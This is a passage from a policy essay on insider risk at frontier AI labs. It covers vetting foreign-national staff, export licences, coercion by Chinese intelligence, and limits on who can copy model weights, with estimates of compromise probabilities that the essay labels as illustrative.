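Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could do the sensitive part of the vetting under NSPM-11, keep the intelligence to itself and send the lab only a recommendation. Congress could also override the California rules for a narrow set of jobs. Either change would solve the lab's problem, but the employee might lose access to her work without learning why. The case of Sherry Chen, the hydrologist who got a year wrong when investigators questioned her, shows that people sometimes need to see an accusation to correct it. If the government keeps its evidence secret, it should at least let employees appeal to someone independent.

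Vetting also doesn't remove the need for licences. Nationals of partner countries can receive some controlled technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials assess for the risk of diversion. The lab must keep the employee away from the controlled work while it waits for a decision. Arms-export licences are a worse problem. The government refuses them to Chinese nationals as a matter of policy, and a lab can't always predict whether a model's answer will contain controlled weapons data. Even so, Chinese visa holders could still do most of a frontier lab's work if the lab kept them out of some weapons-related tests.

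### A threat after hiring

Suppose the Hangzhou engineer's lab vetted her thoroughly two years before the man from the provincial security department contacted her on her phone. The lab knows that her parents live in Hangzhou and that she visits them, and it found no debts, secret employers or suspicious contacts. All of this is still true when the man asks her how her father is.

Continuous vetting might not detect coercion either. Financial checks work best against people like Jinchao Wei, the sailor who sold manuals, or the GE engineer who accepted a fee for his lecture. Someone who steals to protect her father doesn't get paid. Checks on travel and contacts would show only her usual calls and visits. Her parents might relay the threat entirely over WeChat, in private messages that an American employer shouldn't read.

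Government help could include information about whom Chinese intelligence is targeting, which no lab can get for itself. Ji Chaoqun collected biographical details of Chinese engineers in America for his handler in Jiangsu. If American agencies obtained a list like that, they could warn the employers of the people on it, or preferably the people themselves. The possibility of such a warning is probably the best reason for a lab to accept the help offered in NSPM-11. The warning would depend on the agencies finding the list in time and being willing to reveal that they had it.

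The lab can also monitor what the engineer does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that monitoring flags 60% of compromised employees and 1% of innocent ones. In the imaginary lab of 5,000, it would flag five or six of the nine compromised people and about 50 innocent ones. It would miss about as many compromised people as the nationality rule does, but it would flag only nine innocent people for each compromised one, compared with 199. The innocent people would have to explain an odd download but wouldn't lose their jobs. Real monitoring could be much less accurate, especially against someone who knows how it works.

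Graded vetting would probably miss the threat to her father, but it can find undisclosed employers, false histories and serious money problems before someone gets access.

### Limiting what one person can take

A lab doesn't need to know who is compromised if nobody can take the weights alone. Suppose only 50 of the example lab's 5,000 employees can copy the weights, and ten of those 50 are Chinese nationals. At the original rates, the lab almost certainly employs a compromised person, but the chance that at least one of these 50 is compromised is only about 9%.

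The lab could then replace the ten Chinese nationals in that group, which would reduce the chance to about 5%. Or it could keep them and require two people to approve any copying, a practice borrowed from nuclear security. A theft would then usually need two compromised people, and the chance that the group contains two is about 0.4%. Also replacing the Chinese nationals would reduce that to about 0.1%.

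These figures favour access limits, but also show that a narrow nationality rule is much easier to defend than a broad one. Under the narrow rule, ten people would lose one duty, while under the broad rule 1,000 would lose their jobs. If a lab has no two-person rule, restricting those ten could be worthwhile at these rates, though without a government order it might well break discrimination law. In April, Grassley and Banks asked the labs how many people can access the weights and how many of them are Chinese nationals. Those numbers would make a proper calculation possible.

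The 0.4% figure holds only if people become compromised independently of one another and the second approver pays attention. A compromised engineer might persuade a busy colleague that a transfer is routine. She might also know an administrator who can switch off the approval system. Some of the remaining risk comes from outsiders, who can hack the lab or distil its models.

Access limits also help the Hangzhou engineer. If she can't copy the weights by herself, she can truthfully tell the man so, and he has less reason to threaten her parents to get the weights.

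The labs' published plans have not always gone this far. Nevo noted that Google DeepMind planned only Security Level 2 protection for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. That level should stop opportunistic professionals but isn't meant to stop insiders or organized cybercriminals. Nevo blames competition, because a lab that spends heavily on security falls behind if its rivals don't. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the government should treat the labs' security as its own responsibility. But a RAND report on security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care warns that overly strict requirements could slow innovation and shut out small companies.

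Research ideas are much harder to protect than weights. A lab can limit how many people know exactly how a breakthrough works, as Aschenbrenner proposed, but researchers who can't discuss their methods with colleagues will make slower progress. If the man asks the engineer to explain a training method over dinner in Hangzhou, she can answer without copying a file or getting a second person's approval. The lab will probably find out only if she tells it, so a promise to protect employees who report threats may do more good here than closer screening.
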